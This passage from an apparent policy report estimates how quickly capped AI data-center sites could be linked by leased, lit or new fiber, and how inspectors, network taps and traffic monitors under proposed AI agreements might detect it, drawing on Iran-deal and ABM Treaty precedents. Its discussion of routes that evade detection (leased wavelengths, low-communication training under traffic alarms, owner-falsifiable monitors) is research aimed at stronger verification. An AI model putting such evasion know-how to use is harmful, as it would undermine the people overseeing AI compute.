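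Small surprises along the route can take weeks to resolve. In June 2025 Zayo asked to move a short stretch of the route because crews had found a cultural site. The CPUC (2025) approved the change 80 days later, and the state highway department also had to agree. Zayo could keep working elsewhere in the meantime, but a link can't carry data until every section is connected.

One project in a state with demanding environmental rules doesn't show how long such work normally takes, but the carrier RETN gives a similar range for AI sites away from established data center hubs. EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026) reports that developers of these sites now start coordinating with carriers two to five years before opening, up from one to two. That lead time also covers arranging power and land, so it may overstate the time needed for fiber alone.

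### How long buyers wait for cable

Jeff Heynen of Dell'Oro says cable normally arrives 8 to 12 weeks after a customer orders it, but that the wait has grown to more than 20 weeks where demand is high (Fierce Network, *Hyperscalers flex fiber muscle as telcos watch supply lines shift*, 2026).

The wait is much longer for some products. Lightwave's *Corning’s CEO says there’s enough fiber in the world to meet demand* (2026) put the wait for ribbon cable at over 60 weeks in early 2026. Ribbon cable holds its fibers side by side in flat strips, often of 12, and a crew can fuse a whole strip at once. A 1,000 km cable with 240 fibers and a joint every 5 km needs about 48,000 splices if each fiber is spliced separately, but only 4,000 if the fibers are spliced in strips of 12. Loose-tube cable, in which the fibers lie separately, was also on back order, but only into the third quarter of 2026.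 A party in a hurry might therefore choose loose-tube cable and accept slower splicing, especially if it needed only two fiber pairs.

Lead times also depend on the size of the buyer. In May, Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers require 36 times more fiber* (2026) gave lead times of 20 weeks for large buyers and up to a year for small ones. Large Chinese manufacturers had orders into early 2027, and two of them, Hengtong and FiberHome, said their production lines were at full capacity.

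Manufacturers can't expand quickly because they draw fiber from preforms, glass rods that are difficult to make, and new preform capacity takes 18 to 24 months to build. Many manufacturers have also switched production to bend-resistant fiber, which suits AI data centers and earns more, so the conventional fiber used in telecom networks has become scarce as well. Helium supplies could also limit production, because manufacturers use helium to cool the glass as they draw it. The war with Iran disrupted supplies from Qatar, though the fiber manufacturer Corning told Fierce Network that the effect on the company was minimal.

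### Is there enough fiber in the world?

Corning's chief executive, Wendell Weeks, told investors in early 2026 that "there is enough fiber in the world to meet demand." He said his company was expanding because customers wanted its newer, high-density products. Weeks could have been right about total supply even if some types of cable were hard to get.

By autumn his statement no longer described the market. *AI引爆光纖荒！供應吃緊至2028年 電信商長約搶貨* (蘇, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce estimated world demand for 2026 at 577 million km of fiber and the shortfall at 180 million km, nearly a third of demand. Factories were running at 92 percent of capacity. Stocks had shrunk from four months' supply in 2024 to one month's, and some large manufacturers had orders into the first quarter of 2027.

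TrendForce and RETN expect the shortage to last until at least 2028, and the research firm Stratview, quoted by Fierce Network, expects it to ease between 2028 and 2030. Chinese manufacturers are adding preform capacity and companies from other industries are entering the business, according to DIGITIMES's *AI computing demand lifts fiber prices and volume* (2026). NVIDIA has also invested $300 million in three more Corning plants, but Tom's Hardware reports that Corning's new plants will not produce fiber before 2027.

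Even so, one link needs very little of the world's supply. A 1,000 km cable with 120 fiber pairs, the number in Epoch AI's plan, contains 240,000 km of fiber, or about 0.04 percent of TrendForce's figure for annual demand. Verizon's new contract with Corning covers more than 129 million km of fiber between 2027 and 2032. If Corning delivers it at a steady rate, the link would use about as much fiber as Verizon receives in four days. The shortage therefore affects how long each customer waits far more than whether there is enough fiber for a particular link.

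The largest customers have been signing large contracts to get fiber ahead of other buyers. Meta agreed in January to buy up to $6 billion of fiber, cable and related products from Corning, and Corning later disclosed two deals of similar size with other cloud companies. AT&T followed in September with a contract worth more than $3 billion, according to *AT&T shores up $3bn fiber supplies with Corning* (Blackman, 2026). *康宁Q3核心销售额同比增长19%，光通信强劲增长44%，上调Q4销售指引至52亿-53亿美元* (张, 2026) reports that Corning uses these long-term agreements to share the cost and risk of expansion with its customers.

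A company with such a contract could use cable meant for another project to link two capped sites. A smaller company would compete with customers like Meta, and Heynen says small operators are usually the first to hear that their shipments will be late.

### What makes construction faster

**Empty conduit** saves the most work. Builders often lay more pipes than they need, as Zayo did between Umatilla and Reno, so that they can add cable later without digging again. If empty conduit runs the whole route, the party needs only cable, equipment, and space and power in the huts. The party also avoids most of the permits and digging, which took up most of Zayo's five years.

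**Stockpiled cable** removes the wait for a manufacturer. Even the reduced stocks that TrendForce describes amount to about 48 million km of fiber worldwide, 200 times what the 120-pair link would use. Much of it probably already has a buyer, and some will be the wrong type. A party that expected to need a link could order cable early, since a site cap alone would not prevent the purchase.

**A short gap between sites** means less digging and often no huts. Zayo laid about 280 km of conduit in the 70 weeks after it first received permission to dig in California, or 4 km a week. At that pace, 50 km would take about three months and 1,000 km nearly five years. A builder with enough money and crews could shorten this by digging in many places at once. Twenty teams like Zayo's, each responsible for 50 km, could lay conduit along a 1,000 km route in about three months.

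A short route also crosses fewer properties and jurisdictions, but the wait for permission doesn't shrink in proportion, because one slow landowner or protected site can delay a 50 km route by as much as a 1,000 km one.

**A government that waives permits** could save years, though California's exemption for Zayo is only weak evidence of how many. The CPUC had already prepared a draft environmental report before it approved the project, and it made the report's protective measures conditions of approval. Construction could not begin until 19 months after Zayo asked for the exemption. A national government in a hurry could go much further by taking the land and canceling the remaining reviews. It would still face rock, snow and wet ground, but it could pay for more crews and machines.

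**Priority in the queue** may not require a government order. Corning has promised to give priority to projects under BEAD, a US program that subsidizes broadband, and to reserve cable for rural operators. A state with fiber factories on its territory could demand much more. China's government, for example, could direct Hengtong or FiberHome to supply one route before other customers. States without fiber factories would have to rely on existing stocks or on cable taken from other domestic projects.

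### Estimated linking times

No published study estimates how long a party would need to link capped AI sites with new cable. The ranges below are estimates based on Zayo's dates, its pace of digging and 2026 lead times. An "ordinary firm" follows the usual permit process and has no supply contract. A "determined state" waives permits, takes cable from stocks or other customers, and uses as many crews as the route can absorb. All the figures assume that optics, amplifiers and switches are ready when the cable is, which is generous because RETN says equipment orders generally take 12 to 15 months.

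| Starting point | Ordinary firm (estimate) | Determined state (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| New route of about 1,000 km | 3 to 6 years | 6 to 12 months |
| New route of about 50 km | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 4 months |
| Empty conduit already in place | 6 to 18 months | 1 to 3 months |

In the estimate for the firm's 1,000 km route, Zayo's five years from application to completion are toward the upper end, and the lower end allows for a place with faster permits. The cable shortage hardly affects this estimate, because a firm that orders cable when it applies for permits would receive it well before the trench was ready, even with a 60-week wait. The 50 km estimate allows about a year for permits and rights of way, as in Zayo's plan, and three months for digging. It is less certain than the 1,000 km estimate because it isn't based on a completed project of that length.

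If the firm has empty conduit, it spends most of its time waiting for cable. The project takes about six months if delivery takes 20 weeks and installation about a month, and almost a year and a half if delivery takes 60 weeks and installation three months. A firm with cable in stock could be about as fast as the state.

The state's 1,000 km estimate allows one or two months to choose a route and move crews, three to six months to dig from many starting points, and two to four months for huts, splicing, equipment and tests. The total could fall below six months if these steps overlapped more, but few states could find twenty experienced teams at short notice. A hard winter or a mountain crossing could push the total past a year. On a 50 km route, four teams working at Zayo's pace could finish digging in about three weeks, so planning, splicing and testing would take most of the time.

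A party that could lease even one wavelength would seldom have reason to wait this long, because with low-communication training it could probably finish a 100-day run before most of these cables were ready. New cable affects breakout time mainly for remote sites, including those that lack only the last few kilometers to a carrier's network. Remote sites are becoming easier to connect as carriers build new routes for commercial reasons. Zayo alone plans 5,000 miles of new long-distance routes by 2030.

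## What other parties would see: monitoring under proposed AI agreements

Other parties have a fair chance of noticing a new cable route, because it takes months or years to build and leaves marks on the ground. A leased wavelength can be ready within a month and leaves only a contract, some short cables and a little equipment indoors. Nearly all the signs of linking also appear in ordinary business, so other parties would have to notice the link and then work out what it was for.

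No published study lists the signs that capped sites are being linked. The timings below are estimates based on carriers' delivery times and the records of real projects.

| Sign | Routes that produce it | Who could see it | When it appears | Common in lawful business? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit applications | Laying | Anyone who reads public records | Often more than a year before the link works, or never if a state waives permits | Yes |
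| Trenches and conduit | Laying | Satellite analysts, residents | Weeks to years before | Yes |
| New amplifier huts | Laying, or lighting a very large link | Satellite analysts, local officials | Months before | Yes |
| Equipment orders | Lighting and laying | Suppliers and their governments | Weeks to more than a year before | Yes |
| Carrier contract | Leasing wavelengths or dark fiber | The carrier and its government | Days to months before | Yes |
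| New connection at the site | All three | Inspectors | Days or weeks before | Yes |
| Traffic between the sites | All three | Whoever monitors the line | From the first tests | The amount often is, the pattern less so |
| Testimony from staff | All three | Inspectors, whistleblower offices, intelligence services | Any time after the decision | No |

Permits can give the longest notice. Data Center Frontier's *AI Puts Fiber on the Critical Path* reports that approval for a fiber route often takes a year or more. But a permit shows only what a builder might do. At one large AI site described by the engineering conference @Scale (2026), the project team secured permits for 36 conduits at the start and put cable in only some of them. Anyone reading those permits would have learned that the site could add many connections, but would probably have seen no new permit application when it added them.

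Contracts and equipment orders are hard to interpret because there are so many of them. IEEE ComSoc's *KT’s 800 Gbps “AI-Dedicated Lines” for AI Data-Center Interconnects* reports that the Korean carrier KT sells 400 and 800 Gbit/s lines specifically for connecting AI data centers. Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI* reports that Zayo is adding 8,000 route miles in North America, partly to serve large training clusters. Cogent alone added about 70 wavelength connections a month in early 2026. An analyst who investigated every new connection near an AI site would mostly find customers using it for its stated purpose.

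An agreement could make these signs easier to interpret by requiring owners to declare every link between AI sites in advance. Any undeclared link would then be a breach, and nobody would have to prove that it carried training traffic.

### Satellites and public records

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods into three groups: those a nation can use alone, those that require access to another nation's territory, and those that require agreements about hardware. For links between sites, these groups roughly correspond to satellites and public records, inspectors at declared sites, and instruments on the lines.

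Outsiders have already detected one large linking program from public evidence. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, September 2024) described a plan by Microsoft and OpenAI to join very large campuses and run single training jobs across the United States. The next month, Windows Central's *A researcher claims Microsoft and OpenAI may have cracked multi-datacenter distributed training* reported some of Patel's evidence, which included permits to dig between certain data centers as well as Microsoft's $10 billion in fiber deals. Microsoft announced the connection between its Fairwater sites in November 2025, so readers of Patel's work had more than a year's notice.

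This case is encouraging, but the program was easy to detect. Microsoft had no treaty to break and little reason to hide the program, which involved $10 billion of fiber. The evidence also showed only that Microsoft was building links, although the headline suggested it had "cracked" training across them. A party that leased four wavelengths would need no digging permits, and its contract would be far too small to attract this kind of attention.

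Even large trenches can go unnoticed for a while. In 2021, analysts found more than 100 Chinese missile silos under construction near Yumen, spread over about 700 square miles. Arms Control Wonk (2021) describes trenches, presumably for communications cables, that connected each possible launch control facility to ten silos. The analysts first thought that construction had begun after February 2021, but when they rechecked older images they found that it had begun in March 2020. Most of the construction did come after February 2021, so the early signs were small, and intelligence agencies may have noticed them sooner. Still, images had shown the work for about a year before these outside analysts recognized it.

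Satellite images are better for checking buildings than the network connections between them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of data centers in Ajman and Memphis with what companies had announced. It finds inconsistencies and concludes that permits, official timelines and company publications are not reliable enough on their own. Images can show that a data center's reported completion date is false, but they can't show a transponder being connected to fiber buried years earlier.

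Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about unilateral methods in general, which can reveal the broad shape of another state's activities, such as its investments in computing and power, but not reliably what its computers are doing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists properties that parties could verify now or soon, including the amount of computing and its location, which are the two things they would need to verify under a site cap. It is harder to verify whether two sites are working together. For that purpose, satellite images are a less robust supplement to other methods, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe them in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

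Intelligence services can go beyond public records. Baker and colleagues count human, cyber and signals intelligence as a full layer of verification, partly because a state may be able to use it without anyone's permission. But its effectiveness is unclear, and its results are hard for third parties to check. A state that learned from a spy that sites had been linked might be unable to show its evidence to the other members of the agreement.

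### Inspectors and people who talk

An inspector inside a declared site can follow the fiber from the chips to the edge of the building, count the ports in use and compare them with the owner's declaration. Long-distance optics and switches with very large memories have little use inside one building, so finding them next to an AI cluster would justify questions. A leased wavelength is less conspicuous, because the site needs only short-range optics, which every data center has, to reach the carrier's port.

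Inspectors give more warning the more often they visit. Suppose a party finishes a leased link the day after one of the register updates due every 90 days under the MIRI draft, and immediately starts a 100-day run. Even if it reports the link honestly at the next deadline, the other parties learn of it only about ten days before the run ends. Monthly visits would give them at least 70 days' warning, provided the inspectors noticed the new connection.

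MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a related threat, in which a party hides thousands of chips in many small unregistered groups and trains over the internet. Its main remedy is the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes per group, which it estimates would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many groups. It also relies on inspections and whistleblowers. The United States and China, as members of the agreement's Executive Council, could inspect sites at random or on suspicion, and evidence found at one site might lead to the rest. Researchers who reported secret operations would receive rewards and protection.

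MIRI concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such a network secret. That confidence is only partly justified for capped sites. In MIRI's case, technicians visit each of tens of thousands of hidden locations. Joining two large sites takes far fewer people, and most of them already have a lawful reason to be there. On the other hand, inspectors already know where declared sites are.

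Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. For example, if each person who knows about a breach has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 39 percent with 50 people and 99 percent with 500. Real employees do not act independently, since a state can select loyal people and one report may encourage others.

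A technician who installs a leased wavelength sees a routine job, but the engineers who prepare the training run know that two sites will hold copies of the same model, and they may know it before anyone orders a link. Their testimony could give more warning than any physical sign of leasing. It would also show what the link is for, which can't be determined from contracts and cables. Interviews might reveal the same information indirectly, through inconsistencies between employees' accounts.

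An agreement signed soon would have to rely heavily on these methods. Baker and colleagues expect that parties could circumvent technical monitoring until research advances substantially, whereas personnel-based methods could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort.

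### Instruments at the edge of a site

A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a line without interrupting it. Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the best place to start is where a site's few fiber uplinks leave the building. If the site has no other connections, all traffic between its chips and the outside world goes through those uplinks.

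Taps on a site's external connections would be cheap. Cankaya estimates that a site with 200,000 chips serving a language model exchanges about 600 Gbit/s with the outside world. Hardware to tap 100 times that traffic would cost about $885,000, or roughly 0.01 percent of the price of a $9.3 billion site. Taps on the networks inside the building would cost between 0.2 and 1.5 percent of the site's price.

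Each tap would calculate hashes of the owner's traffic, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes, and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the owner keeps the data. Later the verifier would pick some hashes at random, and the owner would have to supply the matching data to a secure computing environment, which would repeat the declared work and check whether it produces the same traffic. Much of the equipment exists already. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the online version of a later paper by Cankaya, the German stock exchange used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp traffic on its network in Frankfurt.

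Checking records after a training run can deter cheating, but the records give warning only if someone checks them during the run. Warning also depends on having taps in place. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes such taps, does not cover undeclared computing resources. A tap at a declared site could still record traffic to an undeclared partner, but two undeclared sites could exchange data without passing a tap.

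Whether the amount of traffic would reveal a training run depends on how the sites train. The two sites in the earlier example each have about 8 megawatts for chips, enough to power roughly 6,000 H100s. At Cankaya's rate, a site of that size would exchange about 18 Gbit/s with the outside world if it were serving customers. Training a trillion-parameter model across both sites would add the following average traffic in each direction.

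| How the sites synchronize | Average traffic | Compared with 18 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| After every batch of 4.8 seconds | 3,300 Gbit/s | About 180 times as much |
| Every 100 steps, 16 bits per parameter | 32 Gbit/s | Nearly twice as much |
| Every 100 steps, 4 bits per parameter | 8 Gbit/s | Less than half as much |

A simple meter would detect the first run within minutes. To detect the other two, monitors would also need to know the traffic's destinations and its pattern over time. Customer traffic flows mostly outward to many destinations, whereas synchronization sends similar amounts of data in both directions between the same two sites for weeks. Copying a backup sends a lot of data in one direction and then stops. These differences should help monitors identify synchronization, though nobody has published a test of how reliably they could do so.

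### The interconnect-limit prototype

For *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a monitor that measures only the amount of traffic. Their test cluster had two servers, each with two NVIDIA A100 chips, joined by a 100 Gbit/s line. Software on each server sampled the traffic counters every 15 seconds and sent the readings to a database, which averaged them over five minutes.

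They trained two language models in the ordinary way, one of them a mixture of experts. They then trained one of the two with DiLoCo, synchronizing only once every 500 steps, and ran models that generate text, images and video.

| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| DiLoCo, every 500 steps | Mostly none, with spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |
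| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes per second |

Traffic from inference (the use of finished models) always stayed below 1 megabyte per second once the models had loaded. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore proposed an alarm at that level and another for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. Training with DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes but still set off the alarm. A hard limit of 1 megabyte per second would have kept the ordinary training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

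Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested traffic only within one cluster, not between sites, where the threshold would be much harder to apply. Two servers answering separate customers exchange almost no data, but two data centers with the same owner may exchange backups, training data and finished models. Loading a model exceeded the limit even in the test cluster. If the limit applied to a site's external traffic, 1 megabyte per second (8 Mbit/s) would be far too little to serve customers, since Cankaya's estimate works out at about 3 Mbit/s per chip.

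A limit could instead cover only traffic between AI sites, with exceptions for declared transfers, and would then be very effective. At 8 Mbit/s, two sites training a trillion-parameter model would need 23 days to exchange one set of 16-bit updates. Even with compression as strong as in the Covenant run, one exchange would take more than seven hours, while 100 training steps take about eight minutes. The hard part would be checking that the declared transfers really were backups and finished models.

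Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge other weaknesses in the prototype. The software runs on the owner's machines, so the owner could easily falsify its readings. The models were small, and the limits may not stop reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference. A simple monitor would take engineers only a couple of weeks to install, which makes it attractive as a voluntary first step, but a treaty between rivals would need instruments that the owner doesn't control.

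### Would training across sites have to be forbidden?

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a design for agreements between rival states that combines taps with repeated computation. The design treats each monitored group of chips as an island, and the owner must be able to explain everything that enters or leaves it.

In the discussion of the online version, a reader asked whether this meant forbidding training across data centers. The reader initially thought so, because a verifier could not be sure that data leaving one site wasn't going to unmonitored chips. But the reader suggested that such training could be allowed if the verifier monitored every site in the run and required the hashes of data leaving one site to match those of data arriving at another.

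Cankaya called this a tricky case because the links carry an enormous amount of data and are hard to secure over the distance between sites. He didn't see it as an immediate dealbreaker, because he expected future clusters to be large enough to make training across data centers unnecessary. If a party insisted on it, the verifier could tap the fibers and sample them at random, so the owner could not predict which fiber it would check or when.

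Cankaya's point about larger clusters fits Epoch AI's forecast, but a site cap would rule those clusters out. Linking separate sites, which he treats as an edge case, would then become the main way to train a large model.

His concern about the amount of data applies less to low-communication training. The taps he describes can handle 400 Gbit/s or more, well above an exchange that averages 8 to 32 Gbit/s. Securing the line is still a problem. Matching hashes at both ends would show that the data had arrived unchanged, but would not rule out someone copying it to a third site along the way.

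An agreement could allow training across sites if every participating site had taps and the parties accepted some risk along the route. A ban would be easier to enforce, because inspectors would only have to find an undeclared high-capacity link, not interpret its traffic. But it would burden lawful owners, who would need approval for backups and for moving finished models. The ban seems better for a party that mainly wants warning, because installing a link would be evidence weeks before any training began.

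Some alarms will be false. Cankaya points out that a verifier can't tell from a failed check alone whether the cause was cheating, faulty hardware or a mistake in the checking software. Another reader worried that a cheater could exploit this, because after repeated false alarms the verifier might start to dismiss real ones. For capped sites, any time the verifier spends investigating an alarm also leaves less time to respond.

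### Estimated warning by route and level of access

The estimates below count warning time from the first sign that would give other parties good reason to ask questions to the end of a 100-day training run. They assume the run starts as soon as the link works. Linking the sites takes one month with a lease, three months by lighting existing fiber and, for a determined state, three months with a new 50 km cable or nine months with a new 1,000 km cable. The figure for lighting existing fiber is a rough assumption, since no owner has published a full timeline.

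Each column adds a level of access to the one before. The figures for inspections assume that inspectors visit monthly and notice new connections. The figures for monitoring instruments assume that the instruments cover every line out of both sites and that someone recognizes training traffic within about a week, though no test has yet shown this to be possible between sites. None of the figures include whistleblowers or intelligence services, which could give earlier warning on any route or give no warning.

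Instruments mostly raise the low end of each warning range, because they detect the training run even if everyone missed the preparations. The high end depends on how early the physical work begins and whether anyone notices it. If analysts took as long to notice a state's new cable as they did to notice the first work at Yumen, the model could be finished before they asked about the cable. Requiring carriers to report orders for links between AI sites could add as much as a month of warning for leased links, which outsiders otherwise have almost no way to see.

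| Route | Satellites and public records | With inspectors at declared sites | With instruments on the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link already working | None | 0 to 3 months | About 3 months |
| Leasing wavelengths | None likely | 2 to 4 months | 3 to 4 months |
| Lighting existing fiber | None likely, unless it needs new huts | 2 to 5 months | 3 to 5 months |
| New 50 km cable, determined state | 0 to 5 months | 2 to 5 months | 3 to 5 months |
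| New 1,000 km cable, determined state | 0 to 10 months | 2 to 10 months | 3 to 10 months |
| New 1,000 km cable, ordinary firm | 2 years or more | 2 years or more | 2 years or more |

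## How much time is enough: the Iran deal, the ABM Treaty and models of an AI pause

Monthly inspections would give an estimated two to four months of warning if the sites were linked over leased wavelengths. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly other parties could act, which nobody has measured for AI. Negotiators have faced the same problem with nuclear material and missile defenses, and they solved it in two ways. In the 2015 Iran deal, they chose a length of time and set limits meant to guarantee it. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted the part of a missile defense that took longest to build.

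### A year for Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for sanctions relief. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, usually in centrifuges. Most power reactors need less than 5 percent, while bombs use about 90 percent.

The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a summary of the framework that preceded the final deal, defines breakout time as the time Iran would need to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon. It put that time at 2 to 3 months and promised to extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years. Three limits did most of the work:

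- Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, all of the oldest type, and enrich uranium in only 5,060 of them.
- It would cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg.
- It would enrich to no more than 3.67 percent.

If breakout time depended only on the number of centrifuges, cutting them from 19,000 to 5,060 would have lengthened it from 2–3 months to roughly 8–11 months. The rest of the increase had to come from reducing the stockpile, because starting with partly enriched uranium saves much of the work.

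The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* used the same proportion in reverse to calculate that, with the stockpile held at 300 kg, Iran would need 13 times the permitted enrichment capacity to break out in four weeks. Similarly, linking 13 equal sites could at best cut training that would take one site a year to four weeks.

But Iran's limits applied to the whole country. Iran also agreed to enrich only at Natanz and to build no new enrichment plants for 15 years. A cap on each site without a limit on the total number of chips would be like limiting the centrifuges in each hall while letting Iran build as many halls as it wanted.

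An agreement with a one-year target for AI would therefore have to count every chip a party could link. Suppose linking takes a month, which leaves 11 months for training. At the chip speed MIRI's draft assumes, about 35 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, and about 17,000 could match the computing used for Grok 4. Microsoft's Atlanta site alone has the equivalent of 769,000 H100s and could do the Grok 4 run in about eight days. Real runs are slower, so the limits on chips could be several times higher, but they would still be far below what one large company owns. To keep a year's breakout time for a run the size of Grok 4's, an agreement would have to put most chips under continuous monitoring or take them out of use.

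### What critics said of the measure

The White House summary gives no calculation showing that a year would be enough. Most criticism of the deal was about other weaknesses, and some came from its supporters.

The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* notes that after producing enough material for a bomb, Iran would still have to turn uranium gas into metal, shape the core, assemble the weapon and fit it to a missile, which would take several months or longer. Iran would also be unlikely to risk everything on a single untested weapon, and producing material for several would take longer. So the one-year figure understated the time to a usable arsenal.

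This extra margin might be small for AI. A developer can use a model and copy it to other sites as soon as training ends, although it may want to do more training for particular tasks first. Even an unfinished model can be useful.

The breakout calculation also covered only the declared plants. US intelligence agencies thought that if Iran decided to build a weapon, it would more likely use secret facilities, a route the Arms Control Association calls "sneak-out". To address that risk, the deal let inspectors follow uranium from the mines onward and watch the production of centrifuge parts. It also required Iran to report new facilities early and buy certain dual-use goods through a monitored channel. JINSA, a Washington think tank that works on US and Israeli security, argued that the deal's limits did not rule out breakout, so inspectors had to be able to detect it reliably.

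Other critics objected that the limits would expire. The centrifuge limits were to last ten years and the 3.67 percent enrichment limit was to last 15, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists these "sunset provisions" among the main complaints. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that Iran would have a "surge capacity" of advanced centrifuges as soon as the initial period ended. A temporary site cap would have the same weakness if owners spent its term connecting their sites for lawful business.

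The one-year breakout time lasted less than a decade. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits that the breakout time depended on. By December 2020 breakout time was back to 3 to 4 months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021).

### How often inspectors need to look

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) times its inspections of nuclear sites according to how close each material is to a weapon. It starts from a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA then estimates the "conversion time" a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon.

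| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days |
| The same materials in unused compounds, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months |

These estimates are deliberately pessimistic, because they assume that the state has already built and tested every facility it needs and has the rest of the bomb ready. The IAEA uses them to decide how quickly it must detect a diversion, and so how often to carry out checks. The timeliness component of its inspection goal covers the periodic checks needed to rule out the sudden removal of a significant quantity during the year.

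Inspectors of capped AI sites could set their schedule in a similar way, by assuming that the software and optics are ready and asking how much remains to be done. The definition of warning time gives the longest delay they can afford:

**longest acceptable delay before detection = breakout time − response window**

If a training run takes 100 days and the link between sites takes a month to lease, the breakout time is 130 days. Other parties that need 60 days to act must then detect the attempt within 70 days of the decision to break out, or within 40 days if the link already works. Monthly visits could meet both deadlines if inspectors recognize what they see.

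### Radars and the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty allowed each side two areas with missile defenses, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. Each area could have up to 100 interceptor missiles and 100 launchers. Limits on interceptors alone would not have given much warning, because factories could make them fairly quickly once a production line was running. But the large radars that tracked incoming warheads took years to build. A country that already had these radars all over its territory could have added interceptors and had a national defense before its rival could respond.

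The treaty therefore banned even a "base" for a nationwide defense. When it submitted the treaty to President Nixon, the State Department (1972) explained that the ban could cover radars built for other purposes if they could guide interceptors. The two sides agreed on a threshold for phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. Radars with a potential (average power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square meters) above three million were banned, with a few exceptions, such as those for tracking objects in space.

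Both countries wanted early-warning radars so they could detect an attack, but a powerful radar deep inside a country could also help defend the places around it. The ABM Treaty therefore required new early-warning radars to stand along the edge of the national territory and face outward. The State Department said this was to minimize the chance that they could contribute to a defense of points in the interior.

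The treaty also required the centers of the two defended areas to be at least 1,300 km apart, which makes it the closest precedent for a distance rule. Each area had a radius of 150 km, so their edges had to be at least 1,000 km apart. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) says this was meant to keep the two areas from forming a regional defense zone.

### Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American reconnaissance satellites photographed a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Britannica's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* puts the radar 800 km from the nearest border. In 1984 the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

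The dispute went on for years. Soviet agreement to dismantle the radar was a main objective for the American delegation to the treaty's third five-year review, according to the delegation's instructions in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down.

The rule on location worked well as a test. American analysts could measure the radar's distance from the border in photographs, without having to prove what Soviet planners intended. But five years passed between the American accusation and the Soviet admission. The delay did little harm, because the radar was unfinished and useless for a national defense without many other parts. In five years, a party with linked AI sites could complete 18 training runs of 100 days each.

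The treaty itself ended for a different reason. The George W. Bush administration withdrew from it in June 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cooperating With Russia on Missile Defense*. The treaty allowed withdrawal after six months' notice.

### The slowest part of a linked cluster

An AI agreement that followed the ABM approach would restrict whatever takes longest to obtain. For a linked cluster, that is usually the sites, with their chips, buildings and power. Getting a grid connection for a large site can take years, while leasing a wavelength to link two sites takes about a month. Only a party that had no usable fiber, or needed a very large link, might wait a year or more to connect its sites.

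A site cap lets a party lawfully collect all the slow parts of a large cluster, as long as it spreads them over enough sites. Where fiber is already in place, the only step left before a breach is the quickest one, connecting the sites. The ABM Treaty did the reverse by limiting large radars, which were slow to build, rather than allowing them everywhere and relying on noticing when someone connected them.

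It would be hard to restrict long-distance fiber the way the ABM Treaty restricted radars, because the whole internet runs on fiber, while few organizations had any use for a giant phased-array radar. Limiting a party's total number of chips would be closer to the treaty's approach, as would limiting the connections each AI site may install. But adding a connection takes weeks rather than years, so inspectors would have to check the connections often.

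### Gan's shrinking window

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long the leader in a pause between two rival countries would have to respond if the follower secretly resumed work. It assumes that the follower starts six months behind and that both countries stop improving their models while their stocks of chips continue to double every six months. The leader has to respond before the follower reaches the leader's frozen level.

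At the start of the pause the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its six-month lag. About 81 percent of its initial progress comes from diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader, and diffusion slows as the gap closes. In the simplest version of the model, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the formula is:

**catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ**

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops.

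In the full model, the follower's own research speeds up as it acquires chips. After one year of pause, catch-up takes 8.61 months, and after two years it takes 5.74, even though neither country's models have improved. A rule that looks safe at the beginning can therefore fail later. For example, if monitoring takes ten months to detect anything, a follower could overtake the leader undetected after a year of pause.

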